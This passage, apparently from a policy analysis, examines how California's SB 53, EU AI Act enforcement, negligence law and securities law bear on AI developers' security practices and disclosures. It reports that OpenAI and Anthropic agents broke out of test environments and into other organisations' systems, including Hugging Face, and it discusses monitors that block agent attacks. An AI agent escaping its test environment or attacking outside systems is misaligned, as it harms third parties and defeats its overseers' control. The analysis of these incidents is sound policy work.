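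There is good evidence that SB 53 changed at least one document. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the law. Anthropic has published a list of changes across four versions of the framework, but it removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

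Both laws focus on very severe harm, so they do little to produce the prompt injection rates that an ordinary customer might want. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from many of its duties. A developer has to publish a framework only if it and its affiliates had sales of more than $500 million in the previous year and it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Z.ai's 2025 sales were $105 million, according to CAISI, so it would have been exempt from the framework requirement in 2026 however much computing power it used, even though it had released what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

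SB 53's definition of a critical incident is narrow too. It includes unauthorised access to weights and loss of control over a model, but only where these result in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights under that part of the law if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified as a critical incident either.

California's legislators left third-party audits out of SB 53, though audits would do the most to verify developers' claims. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, included them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In November 2026 California recommended further legislation with safety and security standards and continuing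 oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission has begun to use its powers over OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had signed the EU code. In October 2026 the AI Office asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The office received their replies on 24 November.

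Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers. It had not fined either company, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

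The companies could argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The timing may also matter, because the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, after the break-ins.

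A European fine could be large enough to change a developer's calculations. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would risk up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. But the investigation could discourage disclosure. The EU's technology commissioner mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well, yet the reported requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed the most. Unless the Commission also punishes failures to report, other developers may conclude that disclosure makes an investigation more likely.

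In some countries the law may stop developers from publishing. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. Z.ai had kept a public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said all of them were already public. It then removed the list, which had given outsiders a way to check what the model could do, and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules on disclosing flaws probably explain the decision, though Z.ai may have had other reasons.

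### How industry custom enters negligence law

Under American negligence law, a company may have to pay for harm that it could have prevented with reasonable care, even if no statute mentions the precaution it failed to take. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, but they do not have to accept common practice as good enough.

The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would probably have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a suitable radio was cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

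For AI developers, this means that "nobody else does it" is an incomplete defence. If one company shows that a cheap monitor stops agents from attacking outside systems, an injured person can cite that result in a case against a company without one. Each company that adopts the monitor strengthens this argument and raises the legal risk for those that haven't, even if their customers don't care about it.

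AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues, much as Hand does, that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. It also warns that existing methods will not be enough as agents become more capable, so a court might find it harder to identify the missing precaution in future cases.

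In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer expects ten serious attacks a year on its agent, each causing $20 million in losses if it succeeds. In its own tests, attacks succeed 5% of the time without a monitor and 1% with one. The monitor costs $2 million a year.

| Invented example | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
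|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks per year | 10 | 10 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 1% |
| Loss from each success | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $2 million |

The monitor would prevent $8 million in expected losses for $2 million, so a developer that left it out would probably look negligent. But the calculation depends on the 5% and 1% rates from the developer's own tests. If the developer had never run those tests, an injured person would have to estimate both rates.

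Liability can spread a security practice but also discourage companies from writing about it. A published test helps outsiders show that a precaution was available and that the developer knew about the danger. Keeping the result private gives limited protection, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Not running the test protects the company better, but it is the worst outcome for security. But a developer that tested its model and fixed what it found can use the same records to show that it took care.

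A rule in American federal courts reduces one part of this problem. An injured person generally cannot use a precaution that a company added after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. OpenAI could therefore tighten its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in without giving its opponents in court that argument. The rule helps OpenAI's competitors less, because a person later injured by another company's agent could cite OpenAI's monitoring as an available precaution.

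### Liability for false security claims

A developer can also be liable for what it says about its security. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue under that part of the law, but customers and competitors may be able to sue under general laws against deceptive business practices.

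When Anthropic went public in November 2026, many more people had a reason to examine its claims. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result.

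A case against the software company SolarWinds suggests that detailed statements about security carry more legal risk than general praise. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, and in 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued it for misleading investors. The next year, a federal judge let the commission pursue its claim about a detailed security statement on SolarWinds' website, although the statement was written for customers. The judge dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, largely because their praise of the company's security was too general. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

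A publicly traded AI developer may take more legal risk by publishing an exact attack success rate than by calling its model the most secure in the industry, because a court can find the exact rate false. But the exact rate is more useful to buyers and rivals. A company can reduce the legal risk by having an outside tester confirm the number and by publishing the test conditions.

Publishing nothing is usually even safer legally. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an important anti-fraud rule covers false statements and misleading half-truths, but not pure omissions. Suppose a publicly traded developer had results like those for Opus 4.6, with no successful attacks in a coding test but many in a graphical interface. Investors who were told only about the coding test might be able to sue over a half-truth, but they would have a much weaker case if the developer had published neither result.
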